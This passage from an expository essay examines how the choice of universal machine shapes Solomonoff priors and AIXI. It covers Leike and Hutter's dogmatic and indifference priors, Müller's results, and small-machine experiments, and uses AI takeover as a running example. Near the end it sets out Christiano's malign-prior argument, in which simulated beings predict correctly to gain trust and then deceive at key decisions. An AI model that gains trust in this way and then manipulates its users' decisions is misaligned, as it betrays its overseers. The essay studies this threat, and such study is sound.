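Fixing the machines first would stop anyone from rigging the choice, but the comparison could still be unreliable. The constant becomes small only relative to the length of the string, while odds depend on the absolute difference in bits. A difference of 1,000 bits means a factor of 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, whether the strings have 10,000 bits or a billion. Sterkenburg makes a related point about probabilities. For two fixed machines, only the t-th roots of the probabilities they give to a sequence of t bits converge. If the probabilities they give to a million-bit sequence differ by a factor of 2^1000, the millionth roots differ by a factor of only about 1.0007.

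Longer descriptions make a comparison safer only if the gap between them also grows. If Ben's theory stayed one per cent longer than Anna's as they added detail, the gap would pass 1,658 bits once the theories were about 166,000 bits long. Beyond that length, Anna's theory would have to be simpler in both of two languages with 829-bit interpreters in each direction. If the extra detail adds the same number of bits to both theories, the gap stays at 20 bits, and which theory is simpler may still depend on the language.

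*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone should agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that stands out enough for people to settle on it. They could still write programs in their preferred languages, counting the interpreters as part of their personal background information. The paper argues that the exact choice of machine then matters little, because the constants in its theorems stay small.

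This would stop Ben from designing a machine around his theory. But the paper treats background information separately from those constants, and points out that a machine with a finite amount of background information built in is another universal machine. If Anna's background includes a command for planning agents and Ben's includes one for continuing trends, they can agree on the machine and still measure different lengths. They would also have to agree on what a program may use without adding to its length.

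## Theorems showing that universal priors can favour almost anything

Ben's rigged machine gave half of the total weight to a single string he chose. More generally, choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the prior weights, and for any hypothesis, some universal machine gives it almost as much weight as we like. If the prior also guides actions, a bad choice of machine can cause harm that later experience never corrects.

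### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

A universal mixture is a prior defined without reference to a machine. It is a weighted average of every hypothesis that a program can compute, where the weights are positive and add up to at most 1. A program must be able to approximate each weight from below. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that these mixtures are exactly the priors produced by feeding coin tosses to universal machines, apart from a technicality about the empty string.

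A universal machine's codewords determine the weights. The universal machine first reads a codeword naming another machine, then imitates the named machine on the remaining bits. If the codeword has n bits, the named machine's predictions enter the average with weight 2^-n.

We can turn weights into a machine by assigning codewords to hypotheses. Suppose we want to give Anna's theory a weight of 3/8 and Ben's a weight of 1/8. Since 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8, Anna's theory gets a two-bit codeword, 00, and a three-bit codeword, 010. Ben's gets 011, and all other hypotheses get codewords that begin with 1. After reading 00 or 010, the machine runs Anna's theory and uses further coin tosses to settle whatever the theory leaves to chance. On this machine, Anna's theory starts with odds of 3 to 1 over Ben's, and swapping their codewords would reverse the odds. The method works for any computable weights,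 because a converse of Kraft's inequality guarantees that suitable codewords exist.

Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, repaired a gap in this proof, which assumed without justification that the new machine could imitate every other machine. The paper also strengthened the result by showing that every prior from a universal machine is a mixture over the same standard list of hypotheses, fixed in advance, with computable weights that add up to exactly 1. If Anna and Ben disagree about the machine, they can restate this as a disagreement about weights.

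Sterkenburg proved that a biased coin produces the same set of priors as a fair one, as long as we again consider all universal machines. With a biased coin, longer programs can be more probable than shorter ones. If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, the seven-bit program 1111111 has a probability of about 48 per cent and the two-bit program 00 has a probability of 1 per cent. But the derivation of Occam's razor from indifference over input strings relied on a fair coin. Sterkenburg concludes that the link to indifference and simplicity may come from one way of writing the definition, and not from the priors themselves.

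A prior's predictions don't determine how much weight it gives to each theory. Some of the hypotheses are blends of many theories, so we can take weight from Anna's theory and give it to a blend that contains hers. Her theory might have a weight of 3/8 in one version of the mixture and a billionth in another, though both versions make the same predictions. Hutter had argued that the weights 2^-K were the best choice because they are never lower than any other computable weights by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg showed that every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights that have this property, and called the supposed optimality "meaningless".

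If Anna and Ben averaged over all the universal machines, they would still have to agree on how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies a prior that gives every universal machine some weight and averages their predictions. This average is itself an ordinary universal prior, and the set of priors available this way is exactly the same as without averaging.

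### Blending in a favourite hypothesis

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, rely on a simple lemma about mixtures. Let ξ be any universal mixture with computable weights, in the same weak sense as before, and let ρ be any single hypothesis on the list. Then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture, for any fractions q and q′ with q above zero, q′ not negative and q + q′ at most 1. The proof takes one line. Multiply all the old weights by q, and add q′ to the weight of ρ. Every hypothesis still has a positive weight, and the total is still at most 1.

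Ben's rigged machine is the case in which q and q′ are both 1/2 and ρ predicts his chosen string with certainty. He could have chosen much more extreme weights. Suppose ξ gives takeover a probability of 75 per cent, and ρ is a theory on which people are certain to stay in charge. If Ben sets q′ to 0.999 and q to 0.001, the probability of takeover falls to 0.075 per cent, and the prior is still universal.

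The lemma implies that a universal prior can give takeover almost any probability. We can pick two histories that agree with everything people have observed so far, one with a takeover and one without, and split 99.9999 per cent of the weight between them in any proportion. If ξ gets the rest, the probability of takeover can be within about a millionth of any target we choose.

*Realism about the external world* counts a claim as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine, so that the theory's predictions don't depend on the choice of machine. But by this standard the theory doesn't predict how probable a takeover by 2040 is, because that probability can be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on the machine.

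### An agent that thinks its actions don't matter

Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI holds a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have used it as a mathematical standard for what a perfectly intelligent agent would do. An environment receives the agent's actions and responds with observations and rewards. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so that the total stays finite. We can rescale this total to run from 0 to 1 as well. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

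The choice of machine has a limited effect when a universal prior is used only for prediction. If a program generates a sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters this limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for AIXI.

Their indifference prior applies to an agent with a lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. The new machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each step. At each step, it swaps the agent's action for the other one if the key bit is 1 and leaves the action alone if the bit is 0. It then passes the result to an ordinary machine, which runs the rest of the program.

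Suppose that on the ordinary machine, action 1 has an expected reward of 0.9 at the first step and action 0 has an expected reward of 0.1. On the new machine, coin tosses determine the key, so each action has an even chance of being swapped for the other. Both actions therefore have an expected reward of 0.5. The agent might work out the first key bit from what happens, but that doesn't help it predict the next one. The same reasoning applies at every step, so all policies are equally good over the whole lifetime, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

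This machine is peculiar in that it has no programs of m bits or fewer and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime. If that lifetime exceeds the length of the key, the agent's later actions matter again.

### An agent that never dares to experiment

The dogmatic prior works even for agents with no fixed lifetime. For any computable policy π, however foolish, and any small threshold ε, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as π's expected future reward under the original prior ξ exceeds ε.

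The construction adds a threat. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays zero reward from then on. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. By the mixing lemma, the blend

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is a universal mixture. Its weights don't add up to 1, but only their ratio matters here. At the start, ν has a share of 1/(1 + ε) of the total, and ξ has the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

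Now suppose the agent has followed π and has seen some history h. Bayes's rule multiplies the weight of each part by the probability that it gave to h. But ν copies ξ for as long as the agent obeys, so ν(h) = ξ(h), and the share of ν is

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε),

which is exactly what it was at the start. However long the agent obeys, its experience never counts against the threat.

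The only optimal action is the one π specifies. If the agent follows π, its expected reward is the same under both parts of the blend, and is above ε by assumption. If it departs from π, it gets no reward under ν, and ξ contributes at most its share, ε/(1 + ε), times the maximum reward of 1, which is less than ε.

Suppose AIXI has two levers. The left one pays 0.1 every time and the right one pays 1 every time, but AIXI doesn't know this. Let π be the policy of always pulling the left lever, and let ε be 0.01. The threat then has about 99 per cent of the weight, and pulling the right lever has an expected value of at most 0.0099, so AIXI pulls the left lever. After a million pulls, it has earned a tenth of what it could have earned. It can predict the left lever perfectly by then, but the threat still has 99 per cent of the weight. One pull of the right lever would refute the threat, because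 under ν such a pull never pays anything.

Leike and Hutter apply the same idea to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI's success rate at one third, which is worse than guessing at random. Agents that care only about the very next reward are an exception. When π is about to get a bit wrong, such an agent expects almost no reward from following π, so it loses almost nothing by deviating.

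The same paper also shows that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost the same total reward as that policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy, computable or not, is the unique best policy under some universal prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the proof to collections of environments that don't contain ξ. In this proof, every environment is paired with a copy that behaves identically until the agent departs from the chosen policy, and the prior gives the copy most of the weight.

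### Scoring intelligence with a universal prior

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on the same prior. An agent's score is its expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, so simpler environments count for more. Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does and others always give the maximum.

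AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter show that this is little more than a matter of definition. They prove that if the measure stays fixed, a suitable dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score as close as we like to the lowest any agent can get.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. We can define an environment that gives zero reward forever if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With another prior, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score.

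Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property, which had been used as an argument for AIXI, does not favour it over any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that, once the two act differently, rewards the policy forever and punishes the rival forever.

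Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as evidence that a bad choice of prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) bases a formal definition of machine intelligence on AIXI's optimality, and describes the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice" because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That motivation supports using a universal prior, but doesn't determine which one. The paper's optimality result is that no other agent has a higher expected reward "under this prior", so it also holds for AIXI with the dogmatic prior.

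### How contrived the bad machines are

We might try to exclude these priors by requiring machines that are easy to translate to and from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their two constructions, and Leike adds a third construction, the Gödel prior. In the table, U is the ordinary machine, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program that imitates U on U itself.

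| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on U | Bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior, policy π, threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log2(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

For a lifetime m of a million steps, running an ordinary program on the indifference machine takes a million extra bits, so the machine is plainly contrived. But an ordinary machine can simulate the indifference machine with a short interpreter, because a million is a simple number and K(m) is therefore small. Rathmanner and Hutter's proposal to require a short interpreter on an ordinary machine would therefore not exclude the indifference machine. To exclude it, we would have to require short interpreters in both directions.

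The dogmatic prior can pass both tests. If ε is 0.001, an ordinary program needs only ten extra bits on the dogmatic machine. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mainly on how complicated the policy is, and "do nothing" or "always pull the left lever" is very simple. If K(U) is close to the 232 bits of Tromp's self-interpreter and the constant is small, the interpreter for a dogmatic machine could be shorter than the 829-bit one for Brainfuck. As with Ben's rigged machine, a limit on compiler length excludes only machines that favour something complicated.

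The Gödel prior shows that even identical description lengths don't guarantee identical behaviour. AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI, uses a program only after finding a formal proof that the program never overstates its own expected reward. Leike builds a machine that also searches at every step for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and would print an impossibly high value if it found one. Assuming the axioms are consistent, it never finds one, so its output matches the ordinary machine's on every program.

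But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore can't prove that the search never succeeds, so it can't verify any program and never acts. The two machines give every string the same complexity and differ only in what can be proved about them.

### Bad priors exist, but ordinary ones may be fine

Each of these results shows that there is some universal prior with a particular property. Leike and Hutter picked an outcome and then designed a prior to produce it. They didn't show that a prior based on Python or binary lambda calculus is dogmatic about anything, and Leike says the machines in these proofs should be considered unnatural. If Anna calculates a probability in an ordinary language that she chose for unrelated reasons, and Ben wants to dismiss it, he has to argue that her language is biased in some relevant way, not just point out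 that a rigged one would give another answer.

Anna can't conclude that her language is unbiased, though. The theorems show that she can't justify her prior just by pointing out that it is universal, because universality guarantees only that every computable hypothesis has some weight. She needs a further reason to trust her machine, and the search for a natural machine is an attempt to supply one.

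Leike presents a separate theorem by Laurent Orseau, which shows that under every universal prior, natural or not, AIXI fails to learn the best behaviour in some computable environments. For example, suppose an agent can always get a reward of 1/2 by staying where it is. To explore, it must give up this reward for a while, and each attempt must last longer than the one before. If the attempts keep finding nothing, the agent eventually decides that its current reward is good enough and stops exploring for good.

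Another environment could be identical up to that point, but then begin to give a reward of 1 for exploring. The agent never finds out, and from then on it gets half the reward it could have got. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. A bad prior can stop the agent from exploring at the first step, but even a sensible prior lets it stop too soon in some environments.

### Why acting is riskier than predicting

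In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg proves that a universal mixture can never do much worse than any hypothesis it contains. A forecaster here loses log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If a hypothesis has weight w in the mixture, then on a sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most log2(1/w) bits, because the mixture gives the sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

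Suppose Ben's theory is correct and has a weight of 2^-320. Over all time, someone who predicts with the whole mixture loses at most 320 bits more than Ben does. If a different machine reduced the weight to 2^-520, the limit would rise to 520 bits, but it would still be finite.

The effect of changing machines can be finite but very large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, a hypothesis's weight can change by a factor of up to 4^c after the weights on each machine are rescaled to add up to 1. The paper's guarantees for prediction keep the same form on either machine, but with constants that grow exponentially in c. Young points out that the theorems about prediction are consistent with the existence of disastrous priors, because the limit on errors for any particular sequence is finite but can be arbitrarily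 large.

An agent's losses can continue forever. In the example with two levers, the dogmatic prior penalises an ordinary hypothesis by only about seven bits, and a forecaster watching someone else pull the levers would recover from that quickly. AIXI loses 0.9 on every pull and never recovers. Leike shows that such an agent learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but its beliefs keep it from collecting the evidence that would correct them.

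One remedy is to make the agent explore more than would be best under its prior. Leike studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. In the example, about one draw in a hundred would be an environment without the threat, and eventually one of those draws would lead the agent to the right lever. Leike proves that the agent's expected results under this method approach the best possible ones, whatever positive weights it started with.

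But some mistakes are permanent, and an agent that is sure to discover the best behaviour in every environment has to try dangerous options too, since any of them might lead to a large reward. Once it is in a trap where no action earns any reward, every action is equally good, so its behaviour counts as optimal under the theorem. Leike's stronger guarantees hold only in environments where an agent can recover from its errors.

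Anna and Ben face the same difficulty if their forecasts influence what people do. Suppose Anna's theory is that deploying a certain kind of AI system would end human control for good, and governments ban such systems because of it. Both theories predict that humans will keep control under the ban, so each year of continued human control leaves the prior odds between the theories unchanged. Lifting the ban would test the theories, but if Anna is right, the loss of control would be permanent.

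## Attempts to find a natural reference machine

Ben's rigged machine is obviously contrived, and so are the dogmatic machines that keep an agent from experimenting. If there were a principled way to exclude such machines, or at least give them very little weight, Anna and Ben could measure their theories on the rest.

### Letting machines emulate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with a machine like Ben's, designed to favour a string of a million random bits. This machine needs one bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

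Müller tries to use this asymmetry to weight universal machines, giving little weight to those that are hard to imitate. A string's probability would then be the weighted average of its probabilities on all the machines.

The weights are meant to come from a random walk among universal machines. After reading one bit, a universal machine behaves on the rest of the input like some machine, possibly a different one. The rigged machine, for example, becomes the ordinary machine after reading a 1. At least one of the two possible bits always leads to a universal machine. The walk follows that bit, or tosses a coin if both bits lead to universal machines. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, those shares would be natural weights, known as a stationary distribution.

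For example, suppose a walk between only two machines goes from the rigged machine to the ordinary one with probability 1/2 at each step, and back with probability 1/1,024. In the long run it makes as many moves one way as the other, so it spends 512 times as long at the ordinary machine. The rigged machine therefore gets about 0.2 per cent of the weight.

Müller proves that the walk over all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The proof constructs an endless sequence of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine M₁ reads one bit, M₂ reads two, and in general Mᵢ reads i bits. If those bits are all 0, the machine runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. Every Mᵢ is universal, because a row of zeros always leads back to the ordinary machine. But the chance of leaving the sequence is 1/2 at the first stage,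 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the probability of never leaving is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289.

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 28 per cent chance of never returning to it. Since the walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine, the long-run share of each machine is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

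### Renaming the outputs

A second proof shows why the failure is hard to repair. Any computable rule that rearranges the set of all strings one to one, such as swapping 0s and 1s, can be applied to the output of every machine. The altered machines emulate one another exactly as the originals did, so a machine and its altered version must have equal weight. A string and its altered version must then be equally probable. But different rules of this kind can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings can be equally probable only if each has probability zero.

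Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too. Strings describe things in the world only through an encoding, and changing the encoding amounts to renaming the outputs. A description of the particles in a box of gas could give their positions or their velocities first, and a history of the world up to 2040 could list events by date or by country.

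This wider conclusion has not been proved as a theorem. The argument for it covers any method that treats all encodings alike. Anna could answer that some encodings are more sensible than others, but she would then need a measure of how sensible an encoding is, which is much like the measure of naturalness she was looking for. However, the argument doesn't show that sensible encodings give very different results. For example, a short program can re-sort a list of events by country, so switching to that order can't change any complexity by more than the length of a short program.

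Müller also shows that some restricted classes of machines have a stationary distribution. In one example, whenever a fixed string u appears in the input, every machine in the class goes back to imitating one chosen universal machine. If u has ten bits, the walk always has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of returning to that machine within the next ten steps, so it can't stay away forever.

But somebody has to choose u and the machine the others return to, and different choices give different weights. There is no uniquely natural class either, because renaming all the outputs of a suitable class produces another suitable class. Müller's general bounds for such classes are also weaker than the original idea, because they don't guarantee that a rigged machine is rare. If one bit is enough for a rigged machine to imitate an ordinary one, the bounds guarantee only that the rigged machine's weight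 is at most twice the ordinary machine's.

### Short compilers in both directions

A simpler proposal is to accept a machine only if it and an ordinary machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. This excludes machines rigged to favour something very complicated, but a machine that produces the dogmatic prior for a simple policy can still pass.

The rule requires an ordinary machine to measure from, and the compiler lengths don't identify one. Suppose Ben's machine is the same as Anna's except that two outputs are swapped. His prints a particular billion-bit history wherever hers would print a single 0, and a 0 wherever hers would print that history. Either machine can imitate the other with an interpreter that swaps the two outputs back. The same interpreter works in both directions, and it takes about a billion bits because it has to contain the history.

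Anna and Ben can each object that the other's machine has something complex built in. Anna can point to the billion-bit history in Ben's machine, but measured on his machine, that history is simple and the string 0 is enormously complex. She might add that Python, Lisp and binary lambda calculus are all close to her machine. Ben can produce as many languages as he likes that are close to his by making the same swap in each of hers. To dismiss his languages, Anna needs a standard of naturalness that doesn't come from compiler lengths, and if she proposes a machine as the standard, she has to explain why that machine is natural.

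Even if the two sides agreed on a starting machine, they would have to decide how short a compiler must be for another machine to qualify. A limit that admits Brainfuck, with its 829-bit interpreter, can't guarantee that a theory 20 bits shorter than its rival on one machine will be shorter on the others. To guarantee that, the compilers between two machines, one in each direction, would have to total less than 20 bits, which leaves room for little more than small variations on a single machine.

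### The smallest machine

Anna and Ben could instead agree to use the smallest universal machine, reasoning that a tiny machine has no room for hidden biases. But they would first have to choose how to measure size. Researchers count the states and symbols of a Turing machine, the bits of a lambda calculus program, or the characters of a program in some other language, and the smallest machine can differ from one measure to another.

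Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, is itself universal. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists programs for it of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. The longest and shortest differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, though they describe the same system. A machine with a short description may also need long, elaborately encoded programs.

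Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine and eventually decided that he didn't want one. In his later view, a person's existing knowledge enters the prior through the choice of machine. A physicist who has learned that certain equations recur often should use a language in which those equations are short, because a neutral language would discard that knowledge.

This makes dependence on the machine no worse than Bayesian reasoning's usual dependence on a prior, but it also means the machine can't be a neutral standard. If Anna's language has a short command for planning agents, the command reflects her belief that such agents are common. Ben may ask for her evidence, which returns the discussion from programming languages to AI systems.

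### How well small machines agree

The choice of reference machine may matter less in practice than in theory. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil have tested this by running huge numbers of very small machines and counting how often each short string appears in the output. Strings that appear often count as simple, as they would under the universal prior. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) presents the method as having an advantage because it requires choosing only a general type of machine, such as Turing machines, rather than a particular universal machine.

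*On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) reported that the frequencies were stable when the researchers changed the number of steps or the length of the strings. They conjectured that different types of machine would converge on a single distribution as the samples grew.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* compared all 4,096 two-state, two-symbol Turing machines with the 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to their nearest neighbours. Delahaye and Zenil started each machine once on a background of zeros and once on a background of ones. They grouped strings that become identical when reversed, when their 0s and 1s are swapped, or both, and compared how the two types of machine ranked the groups. Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.44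 to 1 for strings of 2 to 12 bits and was about 0.8 for the longest strings.

Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, found much less agreement. They ran samples of 2,000 each of three-state Turing machines, cellular automata with a slightly larger neighbourhood, and Post tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. This time they ranked the strings individually.

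| Length of strings | Turing machines and cellular automata, 2008 | Turing machines and cellular automata, 2009 | Turing machines and tag systems, 2009 | Cellular automata and tag systems, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 6 bits | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 bits | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

Part of the difference may come from the grouping. A string and its mirror image should be about equally frequent, so which one ranks higher is mostly chance, and ranking them separately lowers the correlation. But the high correlations for longer strings in the 2008 study rest on few comparisons. Strings of 12 bits form 1,056 groups, and the coefficient of 0.80 covers only 11 of them.

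Two types of machine can also rank strings in the same order but give them different odds. In the 2008 data for three-bit strings, both types produced 000 and 111 most often, followed by 010 and 101. The Turing machines produced the first pair about nine times as often as the second, a difference of 3.2 bits, while the cellular automata produced it about 1.3 times as often, a difference of 0.3 bits.

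*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* later extended the method to Turing machines with five states, counting the outputs of those that stopped within 500 steps. To check how many halting machines this limit missed, the researchers ran 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps and estimated that the number was negligible. The resulting order of the 128 seven-bit strings runs from obviously patterned to random-looking, as most people would expect.

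Vitányi (2020), in *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?*, objects to treating these frequencies as measurements of Kolmogorov complexity and calls the method "only suggestive". The step from frequency to complexity relies on the coding theorem, whose constant he puts at much more than 100 bits. The experiments concern complexities below about 20 bits, so the constant probably outweighs them.

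Whatever their relation to K(x), the frequencies show that roughly the same very short strings are simple on some types of small machine. But Anna's and Ben's theories run to hundreds of bits, and none of these experiments compared strings of that length. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* also leaves open how far the results depend on the type of machine.

### Simplicity realism

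People who take description-length arguments seriously often seem to assume that simplicity is an objective property that every reasonable language measures imperfectly. Carlsmith, who calls this view "simplicity realism", does not assume it. He grants that different measures seem to reach similar conclusions in many cases, but says this could have many explanations.

The languages in question may agree about description length because people designed most of them to meet the same needs. Programmers everywhere want to count, repeat and sort, so their languages let them do these things in short programs. This agreement needn't extend to descriptions of AI systems with goals of their own. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether complexity might be subjective, given that nobody seems able to define it without choosing a machine.

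Even if realism is right and each theory has a true complexity, that wouldn't be enough to settle the comparison. If every good language measured this complexity only to within 200 bits, a measured gap of 20 bits would be almost no evidence about which theory is simpler.

Realists can also appeal to the success of simple rules in machine learning. According to a standard theorem, a rule with a short description that correctly classifies a large set of examples will very probably do well on new ones. The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that it works because there are few short descriptions, not because the rules are simple. Someone who considers only a few rules is unlikely to find one that fits a large set of examples by luck, even if all of those rules are extremely complicated.

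In Shalizi's example, someone lists all possible rules in order and considers only those in positions m^(m^m), where m is a prime number no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long programs. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such primes and so 168 rules. A rule that is wrong at least 1 per cent of the time has a probability of at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, of getting all 1,000 examples right. The probability that any of the 168 rules is this inaccurate and still gets every example right is therefore below 1 per cent. A perfect fit would be good evidence for one of these long rules, just as it would be for a short one.

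We could also design a language that gives each of the 168 rules an eight-bit codeword, making them all simple by that language's standard. The theorem would apply just as well, provided we chose the language before seeing the examples. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer any particular language.

Realists still have some evidence. The theorem applies only if one of the rules on the list fits the data, and a list of arbitrary, complicated programs will hardly ever contain one that does. Short programs in ordinary languages fit real data surprisingly often, which suggests that these languages suit the world we have observed so far. That is a reason to use them, but the match may not be precise enough to settle a difference of 20 bits, and it may not extend to a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet.

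### Simulators inside the prior

Even a perfectly natural machine might produce an untrustworthy prior. Xu describes an argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that programs containing intelligent beings could hold much of the weight in a universal prior, and that those beings might manipulate its predictions.

The universal prior penalises programs for their length but not their running time, so a very short program can specify the laws of a simple universe and run it for an immense time. Intelligent life may evolve there. If the inhabitants discover that a short program generates their universe, they can infer that this program has weight in the universal priors that people in other universes use. They might then simulate those people and work out which part of their own universe a short program would be most likely to read as its output. By controlling that part, they could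 make the output match what those people are about to observe. The program would keep its weight by predicting correctly until those people faced an important decision. The inhabitants could then change the output to influence that decision.

Xu estimates that such a program would take 16 bytes: about 6 for the Game of Life in the most favourable language, perhaps 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction for reading the output. Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes plausible. Xu also guesses that the observations identifying an important decision made with a universal prior contain at least a million bytes of information, so specifying the simulators' universe would take few bytes by comparison.

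The simulators can also concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that they might consider only one in a million to one in a billion universes, because of the reference machines used there, and only one in a thousand decisions, because the rest are unimportant. Together, these guesses would give the simulators an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits in the remaining cases, where 30 bits is a factor of about a billion.

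A natural machine may even make the problem worse, because simulators could predict that other civilisations would choose it. One defence Xu considers is to let detailed historical data determine the machine, rather than look for one that everyone would choose. Outsiders would then have to simulate that history very precisely to know which machine to target.

Xu rejects the obvious objection that a program which predicts correctly and then starts to deceive must be longer than one which only predicts correctly. Xu argues that the deception adds no length because it follows from the goals of beings who evolved inside the program, so nobody needs to write it in. Critics have also objected that these beings can't observe which part of their universe the program prints. Xu answers that they could control many likely places at once.

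Cole Wyeth was sceptical of the argument at first, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why he came to take it more seriously. The universal prior contains no assumption that somebody is using it to make decisions. A program that simulates our universe directly must therefore use bits to pick out an observer from all the stars and dust clouds. Simulators would bother to simulate only decision makers, so their programs need very few extra bits for most of that information.

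But Wyeth also lists many conditions that the simulators' universe would have to meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have room for vast computations. Its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. Our own universe must be computable, and preferably simple, for the simulations to work. Even if all this holds, the simulators have no overwhelming advantage at the start, and they lose weight the longer they go without interfering. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

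The argument is a problem for a forecast that averages over every program. If Anna and Ben compare only their own two theories, simulators are irrelevant.

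## Whether shared evidence removes the dependence on the machine

Anna and Ben may not have to agree on a machine if they share enough evidence. The main defence of universal priors is that, under mild conditions, people who start from different universal machines and learn from the same observations end up making almost the same predictions. Anna and Ben need to know whether the evidence they already share makes the choice of machine irrelevant to their disagreement.

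### The convergence theorem

Suppose a process μ produces an endless sequence of bits. It may involve chance, but a program can compute the probability it gives to each next bit. A forecaster who doesn't know μ uses a universal prior to announce, before each bit, the probability that it will be a 1. The forecaster's error is the difference between this number and the probability according to μ. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squares of these errors have a finite expected total, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives the limit as approximately

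½ × ln 2 × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ).

The proof uses the fact that a universal mixture's total loss here can exceed that of someone who knows μ by at most about K(μ) bits, or K(μ) × ln 2 in natural-log units. The squared error at each step is at most half the expected extra loss in natural-log units, which gives the factor of ½.

If μ has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the expected total squared error is at most about 347. Over a million predictions, that averages at most about 0.00035 per prediction, a typical error of less than two percentage points. Because the total stays finite over an endless sequence, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

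On a machine where μ takes 829 more bits, the limit rises from 347 to about 634, so a forecaster using that machine may learn more slowly but still learns.

Solomonoff also extends the theorem to any two priors where the first always gives a sequence at least some fixed fraction α of the probability that the second gives it. Someone who believes the second prior should then expect a total squared disagreement of at most ½ × ln(1/α). Any two universal priors meet this condition in both directions.

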